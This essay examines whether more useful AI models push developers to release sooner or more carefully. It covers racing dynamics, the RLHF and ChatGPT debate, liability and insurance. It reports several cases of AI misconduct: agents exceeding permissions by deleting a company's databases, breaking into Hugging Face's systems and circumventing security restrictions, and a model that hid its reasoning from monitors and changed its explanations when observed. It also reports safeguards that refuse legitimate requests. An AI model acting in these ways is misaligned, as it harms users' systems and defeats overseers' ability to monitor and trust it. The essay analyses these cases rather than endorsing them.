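# How more useful AI systems affect competition between developers and the speed of deployment

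## How usefulness enters the decision to release a model

A handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. The best known of these frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell access to their models. Developers must decide when to release each new model. Releasing it immediately brings in income sooner and keeps customers from switching to a rival, while waiting gives the company time to find out how the model might fail and to build protections. The decision depends partly on how good the model is at work that people will pay for. A better model earns more each month, so the company loses more by releasing after a rival, but it may also have more to lose from a disaster. People who study the industry disagree about which effect is stronger, and so about whether better models lead to earlier releases or more careful ones.

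### Usefulness and capability

A model's capability is what it can do, whether or not anybody would pay for the result. Its usefulness is how much valuable work it does for its users, which depends on its abilities, reliability and price, and on how easily people can direct it. Benchmark scores mostly measure capability. Usefulness is the property that affects when developers release a model, because it is what customers pay for.

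The research group METR (2026) measured the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness in programming. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source software project, to review 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed a standard benchmark's automated tests, even after METR adjusted for their general strictness (they accepted only 68 percent of human-written changes that the projects had adopted). Some of the rejected changes contained bugs, while others were too wordy or strayed too far from the project's conventions. METR does not interpret this as a limit on capability, since the models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest dates from late 2025. Still, a code change is less useful if someone has to rewrite it before the project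 can adopt it.

A model can become more useful by gaining new abilities or by becoming more reliable, and the first does not automatically bring the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, systems that take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. They ran every task five times and scored whether the agent behaved the same way each time, whether it coped with a rephrased request or a faulty tool, and whether its stated confidence matched its results. Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely on open-ended ones. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base.

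How much reliability is worth depends on autonomy, the amount of work a system does before a person checks it. Coding assistants found a wide market despite their errors because a programmer looks at the output first. A system that works without this check saves far more labour, but nobody catches its mistakes before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be a good assistant but unacceptable working alone. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a system much more useful if it lets people stop checking the work.

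A model also has to do what its user asks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that seemed to know a good deal of basic medicine. Users had trouble getting at that knowledge, partly because OpenAI had trained the model to continue human-written text rather than to be helpful. Following directions well is now a selling point in itself. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), when OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed that the model's slides and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely, and that the model had beaten Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

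Price matters in the same way, because a cheaper model is worth using on more tasks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. It also repeats Anthropic's claim that the new version's safeguards block about 55 percent fewer legitimate requests. Safeguards are part of what a customer buys. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about preparations for the first model in the Astra line, OpenAI warned that its extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Developers lose fewer sales when their safeguards are more accurate, so some safety work is also product work.

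A model that writes code and designs experiments helps its developer build the next model, even if it has no customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. They judge the competitive advantage from automating such scarce expertise too valuable for companies to forgo. A developer gets this benefit as soon as its own staff can use the model, so the benefit creates pressure to use the model internally quickly, but not to sell it.

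### From internal use to general release

"Release" covers several steps. In internal use, a developer uses its own model for practical work before outsiders get access, if they ever do. In a restricted release, the developer gives access to selected customers or testers. In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that developers would always use their most advanced systems internally first. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions that comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to read private code or launch training runs, which no developer would grant to an anonymous customer. Regulators and rivals also see much less of internal use because it produces no user reports or press coverage.

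Developers now commonly restrict the release of models with strong hacking abilities. Google, for instance, initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer can also offer general and restricted releases at the same time. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, and TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to verified organisations and some enterprise customers. Developers restrict release because doing so can give defenders a temporary advantage. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that chooses between releasing to everyone, releasing first to those who repair software flaws, and withholding the model. The length of the head start then depends on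 how much protection it provides and what the developer forgoes by delaying the general release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages between the end of training and general release: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it may advance. During research it runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no live internet access. For Astra, OpenAI also required an evaluation of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developer intends) that could block internal use. The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities and compares the results with thresholds set under its safety framework, the published policy on which safeguards it requires at which level of capability. It adds protections where the model may have crossed a threshold. These judgements often remain uncertain.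 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the relevant thresholds, though its existing tests had not shown this definitively.

The protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests, separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs, and monitors that stop suspicious actions. The developer then hires or invites attackers to try to get past them. In one such set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the disallowed requests by OpenAI's count, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Independent organisations may also run assessments, and OpenAI includes summaries of these in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. This work takes time, and an OpenAI spokesperson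 told Fortune (2026) that a training pause and extra safety work had together delayed Astra by some weeks.

### When another month is worth it

Suppose the model is ready to sell, and the developer could release it today or spend one more month on tests and safeguards. Carlsmith lists what weighs on such a decision. Profit, power, prestige, the wish to solve social problems and the fear of a competitor pull towards release. Legal and reputational costs, the weak sales of an unsafe product and concern for the people it might harm pull away from it. How heavily each side counts depends on how likely the decision-makers think a failure is. With the financial part alone, the choice fits in one line. Waiting a month pays if

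Δp × L > π + Δq × V

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of a serious failure from the month's work, and L is the developer's own loss if the failure happens. L is mostly the developer's stake, which it keeps whether or not it leads but would lose in a disaster, together with any fines and damages. On the right, π is the profit the developer forgoes by not selling for a month, and Δq is the added chance that it loses its market position because of the delay. V is the value of that position, the prize in this contest, and covers the part of the developer's gains that depends on coming out ahead of rivals. As an example of how large such losses can be in another industry, Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, which cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

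The figures in this example are invented. Suppose delaying a release by a month forgoes $0.3 billion in profit and adds 2 percentage points to the chance of losing a position worth $50 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. Waiting then costs $1.3 billion. If a serious failure would cost the developer $100 billion, the delay must cut the probability of failure by at least 1.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this kind of required reduction in risk a hurdle.

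If the model becomes more useful, so that the monthly profit and the value of the position both double, waiting costs $2.6 billion and the hurdle rises to 2.6 points. A month of testing that cuts the risk by 2 points is then no longer worthwhile, even though the tests work as well as before. But if the more useful model also doubles what the developer stands to lose, to $200 billion, the hurdle falls back to 1.3 points. The hurdle rises only when the cost of waiting grows proportionally faster than the loss from failure.

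The inequality includes only the part of the probability of failure that another month can remove, not the overall probability. A developer might therefore think its model quite dangerous and still gain nothing by waiting, if it has no idea how to use the time to reduce the risk. It could then abandon the model, but that is a different decision. Δp is also an estimate, and a model that performs well in every test looks both more useful and less likely to fail. Carlsmith argues that developers will find it hardest to hold back such a model, even though good behaviour in testing does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

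Restricted release reduces the cost of waiting. If, using the first set of invented figures, sales to selected customers bring in $0.1 billion of the month's profit and limit the added chance of losing the position to half a point, holding back the general release costs $0.45 billion. The hurdle then drops to 0.45 points, provided the selected customers cause no failure themselves. Heavy internal use lets the developer keep collecting the research benefit while it waits, but it also means the month carries some risk. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents compromised systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

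L counts only the developer's own loss, but a serious failure would hurt many other people. Economists call the harm a decision does to outsiders an externality. Carbon emissions are the usual example, and Carlsmith compares the release of dangerous AI to them, but notes that the people who release such a system might suffer from it personally and soon, unlike most emitters. Suppose the same failure would cost everyone together $500 billion, of which the developer would bear $100 billion. Suppose also that the month's delay would cost users $0.7 billion in forgone benefits, on top of the developer's $0.3 billion in profit. The developer's lost market position doesn't count as a loss to society, because a rival gains it. Society should then wait if the delay cuts the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points, while the developer will wait only if it cuts the risk by more than 1.3. Competitors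 can also be outsiders in this sense. In a disaster that destroyed every developer's business, each would bear, as Gan puts it, only part of the hazard its own speed adds.

It is an open question how greater usefulness affects the two sides of the inequality. One view is that it raises the profit and the prize faster than the developer's own loss, so developers release models earlier and on weaker evidence of safety. Others expect it to make developers more careful, because a company with a valuable business and demanding customers has more to lose from a failure. Some doubt that withholding a model reduces the danger at all, because wide use exposes faults that tests miss and because, as OpenAI argues for cybersecurity, capable models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

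## The view that usefulness pushes developers to release early

People who think that greater usefulness leads to earlier releases argue that even a company that takes safety seriously can release a model sooner than it would like, because a rival would otherwise take its customers. The rival faces the same choice. Carlsmith makes a cautious version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors go further in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They think a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent.

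### How a more useful model leads to an earlier release

The argument starts with competition among developers' customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a company that refuses to use AI with a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms after its rivals have bought industrial ones. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks also predicts that the companies that use AI best will dominate their markets. If that is right, customers can't wait long for a better model and will buy it from whoever offers it. A developer that releases second would therefore lose more business as models become more useful.

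Safety work takes time that a developer could spend on getting ahead. Carlsmith describes a developer that does less of this work to keep up, though it would do more if its position were secure. Its rivals respond by taking more risk themselves, which puts more pressure on the first developer, until each either accepts the higher risk or drops out. A developer may even release a model that fails its own standards because it expects a competitor to release something worse.

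Adding a second developer to the earlier invented example shows how usefulness could matter here. Each developer has a model ready, and another month of testing would cut its chance of a $100 billion failure by 1.3 percentage points, a benefit worth $1.3 billion. Waiting still forgoes $0.3 billion in profit and puts a $50 billion market position at risk. If the rival also waits, delaying adds 1 point to the chance of losing that position, because the developer misses an opportunity to pull ahead. Waiting then costs $0.8 billion in total, less than the testing is worth. If the rival releases immediately, delaying adds 3 points and waiting costs $1.8 billion, more than the testing is worth. Each developer will therefore wait if it trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise release.

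Now suppose both models become more useful, so that the profit and the value of the position double while the loss from a failure stays the same. Waiting then costs a developer $1.6 billion if its rival waits and $3.6 billion if it doesn't. Testing is worth only $1.3 billion, so both release immediately, whatever they expect of each other. A rule that made both wait would leave them better off, because neither would lose ground and each would give up only $0.6 billion in profit. If the loss from a failure doubled too, trust between the two developers would again be enough to make them wait. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have built a formal model of a race in which teams give up safety for speed.

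The developer also bears only part of the harm. Carlsmith gives two reasons why developers may still release dangerous systems when the harm could be large enough to reach the people who run the company. First, a single release may add very little to the overall danger, so each decision looks acceptable while the risks accumulate. For example, if twenty independent releases each carried a 1 percent risk, the combined risk would be about 18 percent. Second, some people knowingly risk their lives for power, glory or a scientific discovery. Hendrycks and his co-authors apply similar reasoning to war, where they think leaders might accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction if the alternative were a 99 percent chance of defeat. A software company that loses customers is not in that position, though it might come closer if its managers believed the leading developer would end up with most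 of the market.

The number of developers also matters, because they differ in how cautious they are. Carlsmith points out that a developer that spends less on safety can spend more on capability, and may improve its models faster. The least cautious developer could then end up with the most powerful systems, unless the others copy it. He adds that responsible developers may have better access to money and talent, which could offset this advantage.

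Hendrycks and his co-authors are less hopeful about responsible developers. Their example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to be free of the need for financial returns. In 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Several of its safety-minded employees later left and founded Anthropic, which also became convinced that it had to sell products. They conclude that employees' good intentions cannot withstand this kind of pressure. The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Both companies became commercial, but a commercial company can still test its models thoroughly, and their financial history doesn't show whether they did.

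Proponents of this view also cite other industries. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried the 737 MAX to market to compete with Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes. At Bhopal in India, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984, after the company had cut maintenance and training as profits fell. These cases are famous because they ended in disaster, so they don't show how often competition has this effect. Bhopal also isn't really a case of racing, since the company was saving money on an existing plant. The Boeing case is more informative, because the company had so much to lose from a crash and that still wasn't enough to prevent two of them.

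Carlsmith offers the pharmaceutical industry as a counterexample. Being first to sell a drug is very valuable, but drug companies haven't kept lowering their safety standards to compete, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market prevent it. He therefore treats a race in AI as possible and its strength as an empirical question. Experts who worry about competition don't all think a race is inevitable either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, quotes one who expects firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. Another believes there are "very easy things" the industry could do to make the race less intense. These individual comments don't measure how common either opinion is.

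Even a reckless company under pressure to release has little reason to sell a model that ignores instructions or does obvious damage during testing, because such a model isn't useful. A model that passes its tests is much harder to hold back. Carlsmith illustrates this with a story about scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines, find cures for cancer or plan a winning election campaign in return for food and entertainment, but some would take power for themselves given the opportunity. The scientists keep them in a laboratory at first, but not using them becomes harder to justify when a pandemic starts or a rival country begins to pull ahead. Those who refuse the chimpanzees' help may also lose to competitors who accept it.

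If this is right, research that makes models behave better can lead developers to release them sooner, because it removes the faults that made them hard to sell.

### How safety research made language models easier to use

The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs they would judge favourably. The computer scientist Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a contribution to alignment, and he defends that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

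Christiano did not think the simple version of RLHF would be enough for very capable systems. People find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions, and a system might behave well until it could cause trouble too quickly for anyone to stop it. But most researchers he spoke to thought human feedback was too expensive to be practical, so they took little interest in these problems. Christiano wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study how it fails and develop remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. His team eventually refined RLHF until it seemed ready for products, and some team members began using it in them.

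*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 such examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. The researchers used rankings for 33,000 requests to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they had the language model answer another 31,000 requests and adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

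The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85 percent of the time (plus or minus 3 points). Skilled users could already get better answers from GPT-3 by including examples of the task in their request, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given such examples. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

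This was largely a gain in usefulness rather than capability. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on some standard benchmarks, a drop they call an "alignment tax", though they removed much of it by changing the training procedure. They also compared InstructGPT with two GPT-3 models, each trained on a large collection of academic language tasks. InstructGPT won about 73 percent of comparisons with a baseline model, while the other two won 27 and 30 percent against the same baseline. The academic tasks didn't resemble what OpenAI's customers were asking for, mostly help with writing, open-ended questions and brainstorming.

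These figures come from people judging answers, not from customers deciding what to buy. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, but the researchers note that broader groups of users might not. The 85 percent figure also compares InstructGPT with a GPT-3 that had been trained on neither the written examples nor the rankings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. This mattered later, when people argued about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT.

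### ChatGPT and the responses of Google and Microsoft

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. The following month, the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that the reporters thought could rival ChatGPT, but it had reasons not to make such a system the main interface to its search engine. Chatbots mixed fact with fiction and could produce offensive text, which might damage a brand that Google had spent decades building. They also suited its business poorly, because advertising brought in over 80 percent of its revenue and someone who gets a direct answer has less reason to click on an advertisement.

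ChatGPT gave developers more to lose by holding back. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, changed the plans of many groups at Google. Grant and Metz reported that the company had reassigned teams from several departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May. One of these departments was Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse of the company's products. In public, Google's executives remained cautious about introducing new AI features, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022).

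Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, had little search business to lose and a lot to gain, because its search engine Bing was a distant second to Google's. Futurum Group's *A Wild Week as Tech Giants Microsoft and Google Reveal AI-Powered Search* put the value of each percentage point of the search market at roughly $2 billion. Microsoft launched a version of Bing with a built-in chatbot in February 2023, and Mollman (2023) reported that the speed of the launch caught Google off guard. "A race starts today", said Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the launch. Hendrycks and his co-authors also quote an internal email from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, who called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that the company could fix later. Within weeks, users had shown that the chatbot could threaten to harm them.

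Google released its own chatbot, Bard, about six weeks after Microsoft. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today, describes how two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the launch in March because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. At Microsoft, ethicists and other staff had warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking.

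The Google case supports the view quite well. The company had a working chatbot and reasons to be careful with it, and those reasons were as good in March 2023 as a year earlier. The main change was that a rival had shown how much people wanted such a product. Some of Google's earlier restraint probably had more to do with advertising than safety, but in March it released the chatbot over the objections of staff reviewers who were worried about what it would say.

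Microsoft is a weaker example of a company reacting to ChatGPT. Its staff raised their concerns ten months before the dispute at Google, and so about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft must therefore have already been planning some kind of chatbot. ChatGPT may have affected when the company launched it and how much caution it was willing to give up, but these effects are hard to separate from its existing plans.

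The chatbot's threats did not make the launch a commercial disaster. In October 2023, after Microsoft and Google reported quarterly results, Meyer (2023) judged in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* that the gamble seemed to be working out well for Microsoft. Two years after the launch, the company still wanted to be faster than its competitors. "It's all about speed," Jay Parikh, who leads a large part of its AI engineering, said in Axios' *Microsoft's need for AI speed* (2025). If companies can release a flawed product and still do well, they have less reason to wait next time, at least while the failures are embarrassing rather than catastrophic.

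### Did RLHF research speed up the race?

It is difficult to tell from a single launch how much of this happened because ChatGPT was more useful than earlier models, since several things changed together. OpenAI made it free and put it on a simple web page where anyone could talk to it, while earlier models had mainly been for developers. The underlying model was also stronger than the original GPT-3. The public had paid little attention to language models for two years, so many people saw several improvements at once. The publicity then brought in more users.

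Christiano wrote his essay in January 2023, while Google and Microsoft were preparing their responses. He argued that RLHF had not yet made much difference to revenue, because a developer could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers. He also thought others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

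He also doubted that withholding such research would make anyone safer. It would hide how capable the models already were, and progress might then be more sudden when people found out. He thought most of the useful safety work would happen when researchers had systems that were close to being dangerous, so reaching that point late and in a hurry could be worse. He compared making AI less helpful to slow it down with opposing improvements to the tax system so that people will dislike taxes more.

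Oliver Habryka, the main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, was surprised that anyone could say this just after ChatGPT's success. He saw almost no difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 apart from RLHF. Anthropic was the only other leading company that had set up RLHF, and it employed many of the same people. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, partly because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 percent, after Reuters reported a UBS study estimating that it had 100 million monthly users in January.

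Christiano replied that the conversational format and easy access had mattered much more. He thought people's idea of what language models could do was badly out of date, and that something would have corrected it soon, probably the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Two OpenAI models seemed to offer a fairer test, since the company had trained one to imitate highly rated answers and its successor with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter who had tried the imitation-trained model found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. But OpenAI might also have changed the data or the underlying model between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either.

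Then Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, which users called Sydney. Habryka believed, based on another writer's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. He thought its behaviour made it commercially unviable and took this as evidence that imitation was no real substitute for RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. One participant suggested that RLHF improves a model's best answers only modestly but has a larger effect on how often it produces terrible ones. I find this the most convincing explanation of how safety research could have affected release.

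A company with a reputation to protect may decide whether to release a chatbot based more on its worst answers than its average ones.

The two men's estimates of the overall effect were closer than they first appeared. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, including spending inside large technology companies, and put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. On that basis, Christiano was willing to accept an extra $10 billion, or 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building general AI. Both were informal guesses about the effect of the whole product, and RLHF was responsible for only part of it.

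Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it had made no difference. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that most science and engineering has its effect this way. The same reasoning applies to the harm, since developing a method sooner also brings forward the products that depend on it.

A delay of a few weeks is little evidence of how carefully companies behave in the meantime, which was a large part of Habryka's concern. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AI laboratories of the time, and expected regulation to become harder once both were fully committed to AI. Another participant thought it might become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and their smaller competitors can't.

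## The view that usefulness makes developers more careful

People who hold the opposing view argue that customers won't pay for a model they can't trust, and that a valuable company has more to lose from a scandal, a lawsuit or a ban. They add that a developer can win business by being safer than its rivals. If they are right, developers will become more willing to delay deployment as their models improve.

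### Unreliable models are hard to sell

Carlsmith takes the danger of a race seriously, but he sets out this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* If developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects them to struggle to make a profitable robot, rather than to sell large numbers of robots that kill people's cats. Likewise, he thinks self-driving cars will probably be quite safe by the time they are common.

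The argument gets stronger as people supervise models less. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The most recent surviving copy was three months old. Such an incident gives businesses good reason to prefer an agent that stays within its permissions. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) repeats Dario Amodei's claim that businesses look for models that are easily controlled and understood, though he sells such models and is therefore not a neutral source.

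Changes in insurance give business customers another reason to want reliable models. Companies could once assume that a general liability policy covered harm done by a chatbot, because the policy didn't mention AI. Since January 2026, standard forms have let American insurers exclude generative AI from these policies, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions in insurers' filings across 49 states by mid-2026. A customer without cover has to pay for the model's mistakes itself. Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. But these policies are written for losses caused by intruders, so they might not pay for a loss like PocketOS's, where the customer's own agent did the damage.

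Developers respond when customers complain. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of a chief executive who posted on a Sunday that fixes were coming, some that day. It adds that once one company solves such a problem, its competitors face pressure to solve it too.

However, customers can reward only the reliability they notice. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes data once in every 50 tasks. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks a month will see about 20 deletions and cancel. If the agent does this once in every ten million tasks, the same customer would wait over 800 years on average to see a deletion, and has little reason to pay for anything better. Across 10,000 such customers, a deletion would still happen about once a month. The industry could probably tolerate a deleted database that often, but not an attack on a power grid.

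Carlsmith worries most about models of this kind. He thinks it may be substantially easier to build a model that behaves well whenever good behaviour makes it useful than to build one that would never seek power against its developer's wishes. An ordinary customer can't tell the two apart. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, an article in Tom's Hardware, describes OpenAI results in which GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor but was harder to oversee. In an internal test of computer use, the share of outcomes in which the model acted against its intended purpose fell from 18.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent for Astra. But in tests of whether it could evade oversight, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the model sometimes recognised that it was being observed and changed its explanations. Customers benefit directly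 from the better behaviour but would hardly notice the loss of oversight, even though OpenAI reported it.

### Reputation and the value of the company

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, gives an idea of how much a developer can now lose. Estimates put the company's value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, and two customers supplied about a fifth of its revenue. The prospectus warns that Anthropic may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and might then have to withdraw or retrain it at significant expense. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company expects it could face lawsuits over harm its models do. But companies commonly list every risk they can think of when they sell shares, so a long list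 is weak evidence of how carefully they behave.

Share prices are better evidence. In an event study, researchers compare a company's share price around a piece of news with the price they would have expected without it. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) did this for 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21 percent, but it covers only five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, so neither study could include them.

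Whether misconduct damages a company's reputation seems to depend on who gets hurt. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied penalties that British financial regulators announced between 2001 and 2011. The regulators said nothing in public until they had settled the fine, so the study could separate the fine from the rest of the fall in the share price. Reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines, but they occurred only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt outsiders, for example through money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Customers may leave a bank that has cheated other customers, but they have less reason to leave over harm to strangers.

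Studies of pollution support the same conclusion. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, which suggests little further loss from damaged reputations. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss on average.

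An AI disaster might frighten customers even if it hurt only strangers, but there was little sign of this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic did worse relative to OpenAI that quarter, and attributes this to complaints about several Anthropic models and the quality of Astra. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic has disclosed that models circumvented security restrictions too. Still, customers seem to have paid more attention to how well the products worked than to the break-in.

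There isn't much evidence that investors reward safety either. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to measure four kinds of AI risk: misinformation, privacy and security, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. It then tested whether companies' exposure to each was related to their share returns. Only misinformation had a consistent relationship, which the study attributes largely to news about policy and regulation. Anthropic's share offering reportedly attracted orders for several times the available shares, despite 93 pages of risks. Investors might have paid even more for a safer company, but there is no way to observe what they would have paid.

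A scandal may also do less damage to a larger company. Armour and colleagues found that larger firms suffered smaller reputational losses. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic kept a binding safety commitment while its value rose from $4 billion to $183 billion, then dropped it at $380 billion. The article doesn't claim that the higher valuation caused the change, but the sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that having more to lose reliably makes a developer more cautious.

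### Liability stops at the company's assets

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer even if they aren't customers, so liability can give developers a financial reason to avoid harming outsiders. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because it alleges that an AI summary in Google's search results described a lawsuit against it that didn't exist. *The coverage gap* reports that the company says it lost $25 million in sales as customers cancelled contracts.

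But a court can't collect more than the company has. Imagine a developer worth $1 trillion whose model might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. Another month of testing would cut the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $10 billion to society as a whole, but only $1 billion to the company's owners, who can't lose more than their shares are worth. If waiting costs them $3 billion, they will release the model. In the inequality from the first section, the developer's loss L can't exceed $1 trillion, however large the disaster is.

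A law that made the developer liable for the full $10 trillion wouldn't change this decision, because the company would already be bankrupt. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Its owners would also gain nothing from a precaution that reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, since they would lose everything in either case. The victims would probably receive much less than $1 trillion, because most of the company's value is expected profits that the disaster might wipe out. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, less than a tenth of the company's estimated value.

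Insurance could help if insurers had enough money to pay for such losses and charged careless developers more. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, which insures against errors by AI models, pays at most $50 million on its policy. The head of Testudo, another such insurer, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. An executive at the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from a fault in a widely used model, which is the kind of loss that matters most here.

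A small policy can still encourage some care. Insurers often run simulations to estimate a model's error rate before covering it, which amounts to an outside audit. They have also begun to ask for testing records and evaluation results, according to an interviewer's question in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). A company's answers can become part of the policy, and the insurer may refuse to pay if the answers are wrong.

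### Competition on safety

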